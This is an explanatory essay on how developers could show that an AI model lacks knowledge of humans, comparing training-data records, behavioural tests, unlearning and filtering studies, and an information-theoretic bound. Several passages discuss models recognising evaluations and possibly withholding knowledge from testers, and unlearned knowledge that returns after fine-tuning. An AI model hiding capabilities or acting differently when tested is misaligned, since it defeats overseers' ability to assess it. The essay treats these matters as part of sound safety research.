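# Training-data provenance and behavioural testing as evidence that an AI model lacks knowledge

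## What is being claimed when a model is said to know nothing about humans?

Some proposals for safer AI call for a model that knows nothing about humans. A *knowledge-absence claim* is a claim that a model lacks knowledge of some subject. A developer can support such a claim in two broad ways, by documenting the model's training data or by testing its behaviour.

A first example is the theorem prover described in *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), a neural network that searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. Kripner and Straka trained it in three stages. The first used 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about mathematics and code. The second used about 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's library of human-written proofs. In the third, the network tried to prove theorems from a pool of about 97,000 and learned from the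 proofs it found. They released the data, code and finished network so that other groups could rebuild it.

The network's developers make no claim about what it knows of people. If asked for evidence that it knows nothing about them, they might point out that it was trained only on mathematics and code, or they might say that it gives no sensible answer to any question about people. The first answer concerns the network's history and could be right even if nobody ever ran the network. The second concerns its behaviour, and could be given by someone who had no idea how the network was made.

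Where a network can hold knowledge determines what either answer has to cover. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on a great many adjustable numbers, its *weights*, which usually start out random. In the basic form of training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token of a text, and a program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. Training reduces −Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), which measures how badly the network predicted the whole text. If the text often mentions that people have ten fingers, the weights move towards values that make "ten" a likely word in that place, so the network acquires the fact without anyone writing it in. The fact is spread across the weights in a form that no one can simply read off.

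Knowledge can also exist outside the weights. NanoProof's list of tokens comes from GPT-2, a general English-language model from OpenAI, with extra tokens for common Mathlib symbols. The way people write English therefore shaped the network before its training began. A finished model also has access to whatever a user types into it, called its *context*, while it processes that input.

The phrase "trained only on mathematics" covers very different systems. The ideal is usually called a *domain-restricted model*, one trained only on a chosen subject so that it stays ignorant of others. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*. Their network started from random weights and the bare axioms of logic, arithmetic or group theory, then invented its own conjectures and tried to prove them. In *Training a First-Order Theorem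 Prover from Synthetic Data*, Firoiu, Aygün and colleagues (2021) also used no human data apart from axioms. NanoProof is further from the ideal because its mathematical text was written by people for other people, and that kind of text includes word problems about wages and birthdays.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is even further from the ideal. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues first trained it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025). They then used a version of Gemini, a general-purpose language model, to turn about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones for AlphaProof to practise on. AlphaProof solves 99.6% of the problems in MiniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, at its largest computing budget, while NanoProof solves 50.8%. But AlphaProof also used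 more than ten thousand times as much computing power, so the gap does not show that its strength comes from human text.

### Why anyone would want such a model

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) asked safety researchers to work more on advanced AI designs that avoid "human models". They mean any learned approximation of what people want or how they think, such as an accurate predictor of which outcomes people will approve of.

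One of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons is the risk of manipulation. A good psychological model of the people in the way makes it easier to break into a secure system, hide one's activities or persuade someone. They add that a system that models people accurately is close in design to one that uses those models against people, so a modest mistake in building the first might produce the second.

Their other main reason is that reviewers' approval is better evidence of quality when the system has no knowledge of people. Say an AI system designs a transit network for a new city and the design looks good to reviewers. If the system has knowledge of transit but none of people, looking good is decent evidence of being good. If it also has knowledge of what impresses reviewers, the design may impress them but fail the passengers. Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate design in ten is good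 and that every good design looks good. If 5% of the bad ones also look good, a good-looking design is good with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.045), or about 69%. If knowledge of the reviewers raises that 5% to 50%, the probability falls to about 18%.

Kumar and Garrabrant say the reviewers have lost an *independent audit*. They explain this using *mutual information*, which measures, in bits, how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Human modelling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement that is supposed to check them. They compare this to a student who prepares from past papers, whose score becomes a worse measure of their knowledge of the subject as it rises. A system ignorant of people still has some of this problem, because developers who reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again are selecting for designs that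 get past them. But they do this far less often than a training process does, so the selection pressure is weaker.

A third reason is that a bug might flip the sign of a system's objective, which would be less harmful if the objective concerned puzzles than if it concerned human happiness. OpenAI has described a small accident of this kind. While the company was training a language model on human ratings, a bug reversed the reward, and the model learned to produce the text that raters had been told to rate lowest. A model with no information about what the raters disliked could have produced nothing worse than gibberish, which would have been a milder failure.

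*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the best-known design of this kind, "STEM AI". Developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a network's internal workings) to make sure it is not reasoning about anything else. Hubinger expects such a model to be much less able to trick people, and thinks problems like protein folding are valuable enough to justify building it. But a STEM AI cannot help with getting AI systems to do what people want, because that is a problem about people. It could speed up technology, including the technology for building more dangerous AI, without making anyone better at controlling that AI.

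Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who was at DeepMind when he debated the question with Garrabrant in 2021, accepts much of the reasoning but rejects the conclusion. His main objection is that little useful AI can avoid modelling humans. Picking out the one behaviour people want from N possible behaviours takes about log₂ N bits of information, since each bit halves the number of candidates. The most useful systems will be those that absorb the most bits about what people want, and a system that has absorbed enough of them has a model of people, whether or not anyone intended it. Theorem proving is about as good a counterexample as one could hope for, since the goal can be stated exactly in Lean, which also checks the result. But Kumar and Garrabrant use theorem proving as their own example of the difficulty, because it is unclear how anyone would use a machine that can prove theorems to bring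 about a better future.

Shah also objects that human oversight itself teaches a model about humans. Feedback on results can contain almost no such information, as when a proof is marked only as passing or failing a check. But feedback on how the system reached its results reflects the overseers' habits and standards, which the model will learn in order to satisfy them. Shah illustrates this with invented numbers: overseeing the process might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, but add perhaps 1% in a marketing system, which already contains so much. Keeping the physics system ignorant would mean giving up process oversight, a safeguard that Shah thinks could do a lot of good.

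Garrabrant conceded the disadvantage and by then based the case on a different argument. With effort, people might learn to tell whether a machine is thinking about physics or about humans, but Garrabrant saw no hope of telling whether a machine models humans to help them or to manipulate them. Shah was more optimistic about oversight, which accounts for most of their disagreement. Neither thought a STEM-only route was likely to succeed.

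### Four things the claim might deny

The word "knows" is ambiguous when applied to a model. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares five philosophical definitions of knowledge with the way researchers use the word for language models. Many researchers say that a model knows a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". Some of the philosophical definitions require much more, for instance that the model also accept whatever follows from the fact and nothing that contradicts it. Under such a definition, a model that answers Berlin to one wording and Hamburg to another does not know the capital of Germany.

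A strict definition of knowledge is sensible for someone who wants to rely on a model's answers, but it makes it too easy to claim truthfully that a model has no knowledge. A model that answers a question correctly in one wording out of five still has the information somewhere, and a developer who wants the model to be ignorant should count that as knowledge. Even under a loose definition, "it knows nothing about humans" can mean at least four different things.

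The simplest kind of knowledge about humans is *stored contingent facts*, which are facts that could have been otherwise, such as that humans have ten fingers, sleep at night and live for some decades. These facts can't be derived from mathematical axioms, so a prover that started from axioms alone has had no chance to learn them. NanoProof may have learned a few from its mathematical text, such as that people have birthdays.

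*Generic knowledge* would apply to many possible kinds of intelligent being. Under the minimax theorem of game theory, each player in a finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss has a strategy, possibly a randomised one, that guarantees a certain value whatever the opponent does. A prover that can use this theorem has learned something about how to deal with a clever opponent, but it may have no information that any opponent exists. This matters if the purpose of keeping the model ignorant is to stop it from outwitting people. When asked about systems that reason about agents in general, Garrabrant called the prospect scary already, though less so than a model of humans. The scraps about birthdays, by contrast, are facts about humans that involve no grasp of strategy.

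The claim might also be about *the ability to infer facts about humans when given hints*. Suppose a user tells the prover, in Lean, that every member of some set has two hands and every hand has five fingers, and asks it to prove that each member has ten fingers. The prover may well succeed even if its weights store no facts about fingers, because it only has to deduce the answer from the user's premises. Guessing from a few clues what kind of creature wrote them would take more than this, and a prover that can only output proof steps has no obvious way to show whether it can do so.

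There is experimental evidence that a model can have this ability without having stored the relevant facts, though the subject was biology, not humans. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents containing terms linked to biological weapons from a training set, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. These *filtered models*, meaning models trained on data from which material on a chosen subject has been removed, did poorly on questions about the missing material but could use it when it appeared in their context. They had been trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of other English text, so they could make sense of a passage on an unfamiliar topic. A prover with no English could not understand a paragraph about human anatomy, so the hints would have to come in a form it can process.

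The last thing a model might be said to lack is *readiness to learn about humans*, measured by how much data or computation it needs to gain a withheld ability once training on it is allowed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. Training a model only on mathematics might instead reduce the amount of training it needs. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a small network only on formal derivations, which were generated mechanically from 247 logical rule patterns and mentioned nothing about the world, including people. They then discarded its vocabulary, kept the rest of its weights and trained it on ordinary English. It reached 80% average accuracy on a set of language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of English than a network that started from random weights.

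The saving is probably smaller than it sounds. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of their prepared networks reached 80%, which biases the comparison in favour of preparation, and the prepared networks' final advantage in predicting English text was about 1%. The type of preparation also matters, since networks prepared on sorting and similar procedures finished no better on the tasks than the unprepared one. But Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, found a related effect with artificial languages. A billion-weight network trained on these languages before English matched an ordinary network's performance on English using 33% fewer tokens. Skill with English is different from knowledge of humans, but most facts about humans would reach a model through English, so a prover that holds none of those facts could still be unusually quick to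 acquire them.

Which claim of ignorance matters depends on why the ignorance is wanted. For an independent audit of a single transit design, it may be enough that the system has no stored facts about what impresses reviewers and that the task description supplies none. When a system runs for months in contact with the world, its initial ignorance matters little if it can learn easily. Shah worried that a STEM AI far above human ability, if it had goals, would have reason to seek resources and therefore to study its surroundings, and that it might learn about the people there very quickly.

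### The two arguments

We can now state the developer's two answers to the visitor more strictly. The *input-side argument* starts from the *training record*, the account of everything that shaped the model: data, their sources, code, design choices, starting weights and later training.

1. The training record is complete and accurate.
2. Nothing in it carries knowledge of humans.
3. A model has no knowledge that nothing in its making carried.

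Therefore the model has no knowledge of humans.

The *output-side argument* starts from *elicitation*, any attempt to make a model show what it knows, by prompting, further training or other means.

1. Testers tried to elicit knowledge of humans from the model and found none.
2. If the model had such knowledge, those attempts would have brought it out.

Therefore the model has no knowledge of humans.

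The evidence needed from training data and from behavioural tests depends on what the model is said to lack. Testers can check for stored facts by asking questions, for inference by giving hints first, and for readiness to learn by training the model further and measuring how much training it needs. To rule out stored facts using the training data, a developer has to show that the data contain no information about people. To rule out readiness to learn, the developer would have to show that nothing in the training, including formal logic, makes people easier to learn about.

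## What does a failed test show?

The output-side argument assumes that if the model had any knowledge of humans, testers would have found it. No real test can make this certain. The more probable it is, the more a failed test, meaning one that finds no knowledge, should change anyone's mind.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the exact relation. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the knowledge. Let c be the test's *catch rate*, the probability that it would find the knowledge if the knowledge were there. Assume for now that an ignorant model always fails. A failure can then come about in two ways: the model has the knowledge and the test misses it, which has probability p(1 − c), or the model is ignorant, which has probability 1 − p. After a failure, the probability that the model has the knowledge is

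p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)].

Suppose the tester starts with even odds that the model has the knowledge, so p = 0.5. If the test would detect the knowledge 90% of the time, a failed test lowers that probability to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. If the test would detect it only 30% of the time, the probability falls to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.5), or about 41%, which is not much lower than the original 50%.

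What a tester should conclude from a failure also depends on how likely the knowledge seemed before the test. A tester who was 90% sure that the model had the knowledge, perhaps because it was trained on much of the web, should still give it a 47% chance after a failure on the better test. A tester who started at 10%, because the training text was all mathematics, should drop to about 1%.

The catch rate is harder to establish than p, which people can at least argue about openly. To measure it, testers would need a group of models that have the knowledge but don't show it under ordinary questioning, so that they could count how many the test exposed. But anyone who could identify such models would already have a better test. Researchers usually make them instead. They take a model that plainly has the knowledge, suppress that knowledge, and see whether the test brings it back. This gives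 the catch rate for only one way of suppressing knowledge in one model.

That figure may not carry over to another model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) studied how well models can tell a test from ordinary use. They showed each model transcripts of conversations and asked questions such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. Earlier researchers had picked five questions that worked well on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and used them on every model. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen because they work well on one model can do little better than chance on another, and that nobody can tell in advance which models a fixed set will suit. A tester using a badly matched set would wrongly conclude that the model lacked this ability.

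Running more tests looks like a way out. If ten tests each have a 30% catch rate and their misses are independent, the probability that all ten miss is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, and a tester who started at even odds ends up just below 3%. But tests that the same people write in the same format tend to miss the same things. Suppose that 40% of the models with the knowledge have it in a form that no test of this kind can reach, and that each test has an even chance of finding it in the other 60%. Each test still catches 30% overall. The probability that n tests all miss is now

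0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5ⁿ,

which never falls below 0.4. After ten failures, the probability that the knowledge is there is still about 29%, and a thousand more tests of the same kind would hardly change it.

### Why a test misses knowledge that is there

A test can miss because nobody asked the right question, because the method was too weak, or because the model withheld what it had.

Choosing the right question is difficult because a model may name a person's mother correctly but fail when given the mother and asked for the child. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tested whether models had forgotten certain facts by asking for them directly, indirectly and in reverse. It counted a fact as remembered if the model answered any one wording correctly.

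The form of the answer also matters. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines tests of *unlearning*, which is further training meant to erase a subject from a finished model. With a specially optimised prompt, the model's accuracy on a set of biology questions was 53.9% when it chose the letter of one of four options and 26.3% when the researchers judged the answer it generated in words. The prompt may only have made the model better at choosing letters, so the researchers don't conclude that the higher score is the true one. But a tester who had used only one format would have had no reason to suspect the other result.

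This problem is extreme for a theorem prover like NanoProof, which reads and writes Lean. If a developer reports that it gives no sensible answer to questions about people, that is a failed test with a catch rate close to zero, so the formula gives roughly the same probability as before the test.

Even the right question may fail to reveal knowledge that a model still has. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment in which Łucki and colleagues used unlearning to remove hazardous biology from a model with 7 billion weights. The model then answered 29.9% of questions on the subject correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers next applied *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model, using just five samples of material that the model was supposed to keep. Accuracy rose to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before the unlearning. The model had therefore kept almost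 all of the knowledge it seemed to have lost.

Other researchers found the same thing by accident. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), they trained a model to forget a collection of news articles, then fine-tuned it on general chat examples to repair its ability to answer questions. The fine-tuning also restored its memory of the articles. Since the chat examples were unlikely to overlap with the news, the researchers concluded that the articles had stayed in the weights.

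Even fine-tuning can be too weak a test if the tester chooses the wrong examples. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) took models that had been through unlearning and fine-tuned them on harmless text. Text about the same people or things in a different format did not bring the forgotten answers back, but text in the same format about entirely different ones did. A sensible tester might well have tried only the related text.

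The remaining possibility is that a model has the knowledge and could show it, but doesn't. This would require it to recognise tests, which current models can often do. Li and colleagues gave 12 models a collection of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They measured how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, for which guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and newer models from the same company did better than older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity could be used to separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it studied.

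A model can recognise a test without acting on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. But it also describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That assessment concerned the model's conduct, not its knowledge, but tests of either are less reliable if a model behaves differently when tested.

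A model that knows nothing about humans can't deliberately withhold knowledge from its testers, because it would need some idea of them to hide anything. Withholding still matters when testing whether a domain-restricted model knows about humans. The catch rate depends on what would happen if the model did have that knowledge, and such a model might be able to withhold it. It could do so on every behavioural test, which would create a shared blind spot that repetition can't remove.

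### Two models that fail the same test

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a hidden ability may be indistinguishable, by behaviour alone, from a model without that ability. O'Brien and colleagues built models of both kinds in *Deep Ignorance* (revised 2026).

To make the ignorant models, the researchers listed 6,178 technical terms and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. Their stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training text. A looser filter used a small classifier to restore some of the harmless documents in the last stage of training. Because no filter is perfect, an "ignorant" model here is one that has seen very little of the subject. The researchers also trained an unfiltered model with the same design on the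 same number of tokens, about 550 billion, so any large difference between the models should come from the missing text.

To make a model that had the knowledge but didn't show it, the researchers applied *circuit breaking* to the unfiltered model, which had already learned the biology. Circuit breaking is additional training that scrambles a network's internal activity whenever it processes text on an unwanted subject.

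O'Brien and colleagues had to fix their test before they could use it. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard set of questions, and three other language models that saw only the answers scored between 50% and 55%. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones about 34%, above the 25% expected from guessing. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones fell to about chance. Much of their above-chance score on the multiple-choice version may therefore have come from skill at multiple choice.

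They also checked whether the filtered models failed because filtering had removed examples of exam questions. Fine-tuning on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents about other subjects raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about two percentage points each, so the gap between them remained.

On plain questions, the filtered models and the one with circuit breaking were hard to tell apart. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on multiple choice, and filtering slightly lower ones when the models rated answers separately. The differences appeared when the researchers did something more than ask:

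| What the researchers did | Filtered models | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | Scores did not improve | Scores rebounded quickly |
| Fine-tuned on the withheld kind of paper, up to 305 million tokens | Scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's | Scores returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little training |
| Put a passage containing the answer in the prompt | Scores came close to the unfiltered model's | Model mostly failed to use the passage |
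| Fine-tuned on the papers, then supplied the passage | Models used the passage | Model used the passage |

The Wikipedia result is the best evidence that the two failures had different causes. A model could hardly have learned the answers to specialist questions about viruses from general encyclopaedia text, so the model with circuit breaking must have known most of them already. The same training did not help the filtered models, as one would expect if they had little to recover.

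O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models scored near chance without the summaries and did well with them, while the model that had learned the subject did badly even when given a summary containing the answer. A tester who relied only on the test with summaries would have misjudged which models lacked the knowledge.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a similar reversal in medicine. They used a classifier to pick out individual medical tokens instead of removing whole documents. In one version, the model could read these tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In a stricter version, they replaced the tokens with a blank placeholder. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. With the stricter version, the largest model predicted medical text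 only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth.

Models trained with token filtering scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did about as well as unfiltered models on subjects outside biology and medicine. Their free-form answers were often fluent nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". They could still recognise medical text. A simple classifier that read their internal activity separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as one attached to an unfiltered model. It did worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suspect that the models were distinguishing familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, a model with no knowledge of people might still react distinctively to text about them, and a tester could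 mistake this for knowledge.

Rathi and Radford then compared their filtered models with one from which they had tried to erase medicine after training. At first the erased model seemed to know less, since it was much worse at predicting medical text. But when they fine-tuned the models on medical papers, the erased model improved almost at once. The model with the strictest token filtering needed 13 times as many tokens as the erased model to match an unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many, so not every filter makes the knowledge much harder to acquire than erasure does.

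These experiments support the idea that withholding data can produce real ignorance, but knowledge of humans is a harder case than virology or medicine. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* successes with whole scientific fields and failures with narrow scientific topics and with general tendencies such as toxic language. Almost everything people write contains information about people, so a filter that removed it from web text would leave very little. The results are more encouraging for a prover whose data contained almost nothing about people in the first place. But they come from models with at most 6.9 billion weights, and Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn from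 the few examples a filter misses.

### What fine-tuning adds to a test

Fine-tuning detects knowledge more often than questioning alone because it brings out knowledge that questions miss, whether because of their wording or because later training has suppressed it. If a model still shows no sign of the knowledge after fine-tuning that reliably revives suppressed knowledge in similar models, that is much stronger evidence of ignorance than any number of unanswered questions. The strength of this evidence still depends on how closely the model resembles those models, since it might hide its knowledge in a way that nobody has yet deliberately produced.

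If the model does recover, the result is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning can teach knowledge as well as reveal it. The simple formula no longer holds, since it assumed that a model without the knowledge always fails. Suppose, for illustration, that a given amount of fine-tuning would produce good scores in 95% of models that already had the knowledge and in 60% of models that lacked it. A good score would then raise the probability that the model already had the knowledge from 50% to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.6), or about 61%.

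*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) showed how quickly a model that lacks knowledge can acquire it. Protein language models predict sequences of amino acids much as ordinary language models predict words. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights on data without viral proteins. Their broadest filter also removed close relatives of those proteins. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral sequences, and the larger ones were also worse at predicting how mutations would affect viral proteins. Performance on other proteins barely changed.

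The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld sequences. At every size, the filtered models caught up with the unfiltered ones at predicting viral sequences within about 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in the original training. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much bigger models. Because the filtered models had never seen the viral proteins, they learned this ability during fine-tuning rather than recovering it.

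Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that anyone with suitable data could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100, based on the roughly $50 price of one of that paper's fine-tuning runs. The estimate may be slightly too low, because *Deep Ignorance* reports that its filtered models were still noticeably behind the unfiltered one at the end of those runs. The data are the larger expense. *Deep Ignorance* cites a figure of over $200,000 for creating both the collection of papers and questions it used and similar material on other hazards, and suggests that this cost may protect a filtered model better than the price of computing does. A model ignorant of humans would not have this protection, because text about humans is the easiest kind to find.

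Fine-tuning only on unrelated material, as in the Wikipedia test, makes it less likely that the test itself teaches the model something, but doesn't rule it out. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, it closed 63% of its original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations, though only 33% on a separate set of viral measurements. The model had no viral knowledge to uncover, but it had become better at the task in general, and some of that improvement carried over to viruses.

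Feng and colleagues found the same problem with facts about invented people. They tested a small language model, Phi-1.5, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 fictitious authors. These authors were invented after the model's release, so it couldn't have known anything about them. Fine-tuning on some of the questions still made it significantly better at the others, which concerned different authors. Feng and colleagues attribute this to accidental patterns in the questions that help a model guess. O'Brien and colleagues may have seen the same effect when they trained filtered models on biology papers that another model had deliberately filled with errors, since scores on the real questions often went up.

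Prompts can also supply the answers. Feng and colleagues examined a method that searches for a 100-token string to recover erased knowledge from a model. With about 32,000 possible tokens, such a string can carry roughly 1,500 bits of information. On one test, the method had produced correct answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-way questions, which amount to some 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle have contained the answers itself. To test whether this could happen in practice, they made a copy of a model that, unlike the original, had memorised the test, and optimised a string on the copy. When they gave that string to the original, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

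Counting bits can also help to tell hidden knowledge from new learning. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure called *excess description length*:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's surprisal, in bits, on the i-th training answer just before learning from it, and L is the finished model's average surprisal on answers to new questions. The sum estimates how much useful information the model gained from the training answers. Suppose a model starts by guessing evenly among four options, which gives a surprisal of 2 bits per question, and ends at 0.2 bits. The sum is about 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits if the model stays at 2 bits for five examples and then drops straight to 0.2, but about 900 bits if it improves steadily over a thousand examples.

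The answers to 300 unrelated questions would take about 600 bits, so nine bits can't contain them. If the model can now answer those questions, most of the information must have come from somewhere else, most obviously its weights. This reasoning works well for stored contingent facts. If a prover saw five examples about human anatomy and then gave the usual human lifespan and the length of a pregnancy, it would be hard to believe that it had worked them out on the spot.

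The reasoning is much weaker for a skill or a rule. Donoway and colleagues show with simple models that one example can be enough to identify the correct rule among many, and the model can then use that rule to answer many other questions. They also find that learning a task's format causes an early improvement separate from any gain in ability. A prover that quickly became good at anticipating people's choices might have had a hidden model of people, or it might have applied game theory to a few examples.

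This uncertainty matters little for a claim about readiness to learn. Fine-tuning directly measures how much data or computation a model needs to gain a withheld ability, and needing little counts against the claim whatever the reason. Whether it also counts against a claim that the model has no such knowledge now depends entirely on why the model needed so little.

A control is the natural way to tell whether a model that improves after fine-tuning had hidden knowledge or just learned quickly. Testers would take a second model, as similar as possible to the first but certainly without the knowledge, and fine-tune both in the same way. If the first improved much faster, hidden knowledge would be the likely explanation. If both improved at the same rate, quick learning would be enough to explain the improvement. But the same kind of test can't establish that the control lacks the knowledge,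 so testers have to rely on what went into its training.

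## When does a training record imply ignorance?

Inferring a control's ignorance from what went into its training depends on the input-side argument, including its premise that all of a model's knowledge was carried by something in its making. A version of this premise is a theorem of information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing can reveal about another. The theorem is stronger than any test result, but it applies only to some kinds of knowledge.

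### The information bound

Information theory measures information as a reduction in uncertainty, which makes it hard to apply to a settled fact, such as that humans have ten fingers. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that in Claude Shannon's original theory, anything that isn't random contains no information. The way round this is to imagine many possible worlds, in which builders with different bodies and minds made the model, and to give each world a probability.

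The argument then needs five symbols:

- H is the facts about whoever built the model. They vary from world to world, and in the actual world they are the facts about humans.
- D is the training data.
- A is the design choices: the code, the structure of the network, and settings such as how far training shifts each weight at a time.
- S is the starting weights, plus any random numbers that training uses.
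- W is the finished weights.

I(X;Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, meaning that learning one does not help in guessing the other.

Suppose that H can affect W only through D, A and S. Then

I(H; W) ≤ I(H; D, A, S).

The finished weights cannot contain more information about the builders than the data, design and starting weights contain together. Mathematicians call this the data-processing inequality.

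Lecture slides by Xie summarise this result as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". The proof, which Tulsiani (2025) gives in *Information and Coding Theory*, has two steps. First, training is a calculation, so anyone who has D, A and S can run it to obtain W. All four together therefore give the same information about H as D, A and S. Second, losing evidence can't reduce uncertainty on average, so W alone gives no more information about H than all four together, and so no more than D, A and S.

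### An example with sixteen builders

Suppose sixteen kinds of builder, all equally likely, could have made the model. The uncertainty about H is then log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and a blind guess is right one time in sixteen. For simplicity, suppose also that the design and starting weights are independent of the builder, so only the data can carry information about the builder.

If the data are coin tosses, they are equally probable under all sixteen kinds of builder. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the probability of each kind at 1/16. The uncertainty is still 4 bits, so the data carry 0 bits about the builder.

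Now suppose the data are sums written in the builders' own numerals. Four kinds of builder use base eight, four use base ten, four use base twelve and four use base sixteen. Base-ten numerals rule out twelve kinds and leave four that are equally likely. The remaining uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the data carry 4 − 2 = 2 bits about the kind of builder. The result is the same for the other bases. By the inequality, the weights carry at most 2 bits.

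The training record contains nothing that distinguishes the four remaining kinds, so the best guess from it is now right one time in four. No model trained on these data can do better, because anyone with the record could match it by rerunning the training and adopting the resulting model's answer.

Small amounts of information add up. If the data also included calendar problems, and the length of the week singled out one of the four remaining kinds, the total would be 4 bits and the builder's identity would be certain.

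The number of bits depends on which worlds count as possible. If all sixteen kinds of builder counted in base ten, the numerals would carry no information about the builder, so a developer could get a low figure by considering only builders much like humans. A figure of zero is more robust, because data that are equally probable under every kind of builder on the list carry 0 bits however likely each kind is. Critics could then dispute only which kinds are on the list.

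A measurement in bits is also an average, so it can hide a small chance that the whole secret is revealed. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) compares two programs that handle a 64-bit secret. One always reveals the last nine bits, while the other reveals the whole secret about one time in eight and otherwise very little. The first program leaks more by Shannon's measure, but an attacker with a single guess succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁵ against the first and more than 1/8 against the second. Similarly, data with an even chance of containing the builder's signature, and no other clue, carry the same 2 bits as the numerals, but the best guess would be right about 53% of the time with these data and 25% with the numerals. A developer should therefore report the chance of a correct guess as well as the number of bits.

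When H is very detailed, a small number of bits does limit guessing. *Properties of measures of information*, a set of lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, proves that if there are M equally likely possibilities, any method of guessing succeeds with probability at most (I + 1) / log₂ M, where I is the mutual information. For sixteen builders and 2 bits, this limit is 75%, which is too high to be much use. Suppose instead that H consists of the answers to 100 independent yes-or-no questions about the builders' bodies, and that the data carry 4 bits. The chance of getting all 100 right is then at most 5%. But the model might still know four of the answers for certain, and the bound doesn't identify which four.

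### Why the bound is stronger than a test

The proof does not depend on how the network works or how it is questioned. If a tester's question does not depend on H, the model's answer is a further calculation from W, so by the same inequality it carries no more information about H than W does. The same is true of reading the network's internal activity or fine-tuning it on coin tosses. The tester does not need to estimate the catch rate. The bound also holds if the model deliberately withholds what it knows, because it limits how much the model could know about H.

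Greater intelligence doesn't help the model either. In the base-ten sums example, a superhuman model and a mediocre one both have at most a one-in-four chance of naming the builder. A failed behavioural test can't show that such a limit holds however capable the model is, since a more capable model might hide its knowledge better.

A low value of the bound implies ignorance, but a high value doesn't imply knowledge. As Finzi and colleagues stress, Shannon's theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. To any realistic observer without the key, the output of a good random-number program looks like noise. An encyclopaedia encrypted with such output could carry a great deal of information about humans, but a real model could still learn nothing from it.

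### What the bound leaves out

The bound does not limit knowledge of things that are true in every possible world. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned superhuman chess from only the rules and games against itself. The rules take little space, but the trained network contains megabytes of openings and tactics. Finzi and colleagues note that, on Shannon's measure, AlphaZero has learned almost nothing, because all its knowledge follows from the rules. They propose a different measure, *epiplexity*, of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

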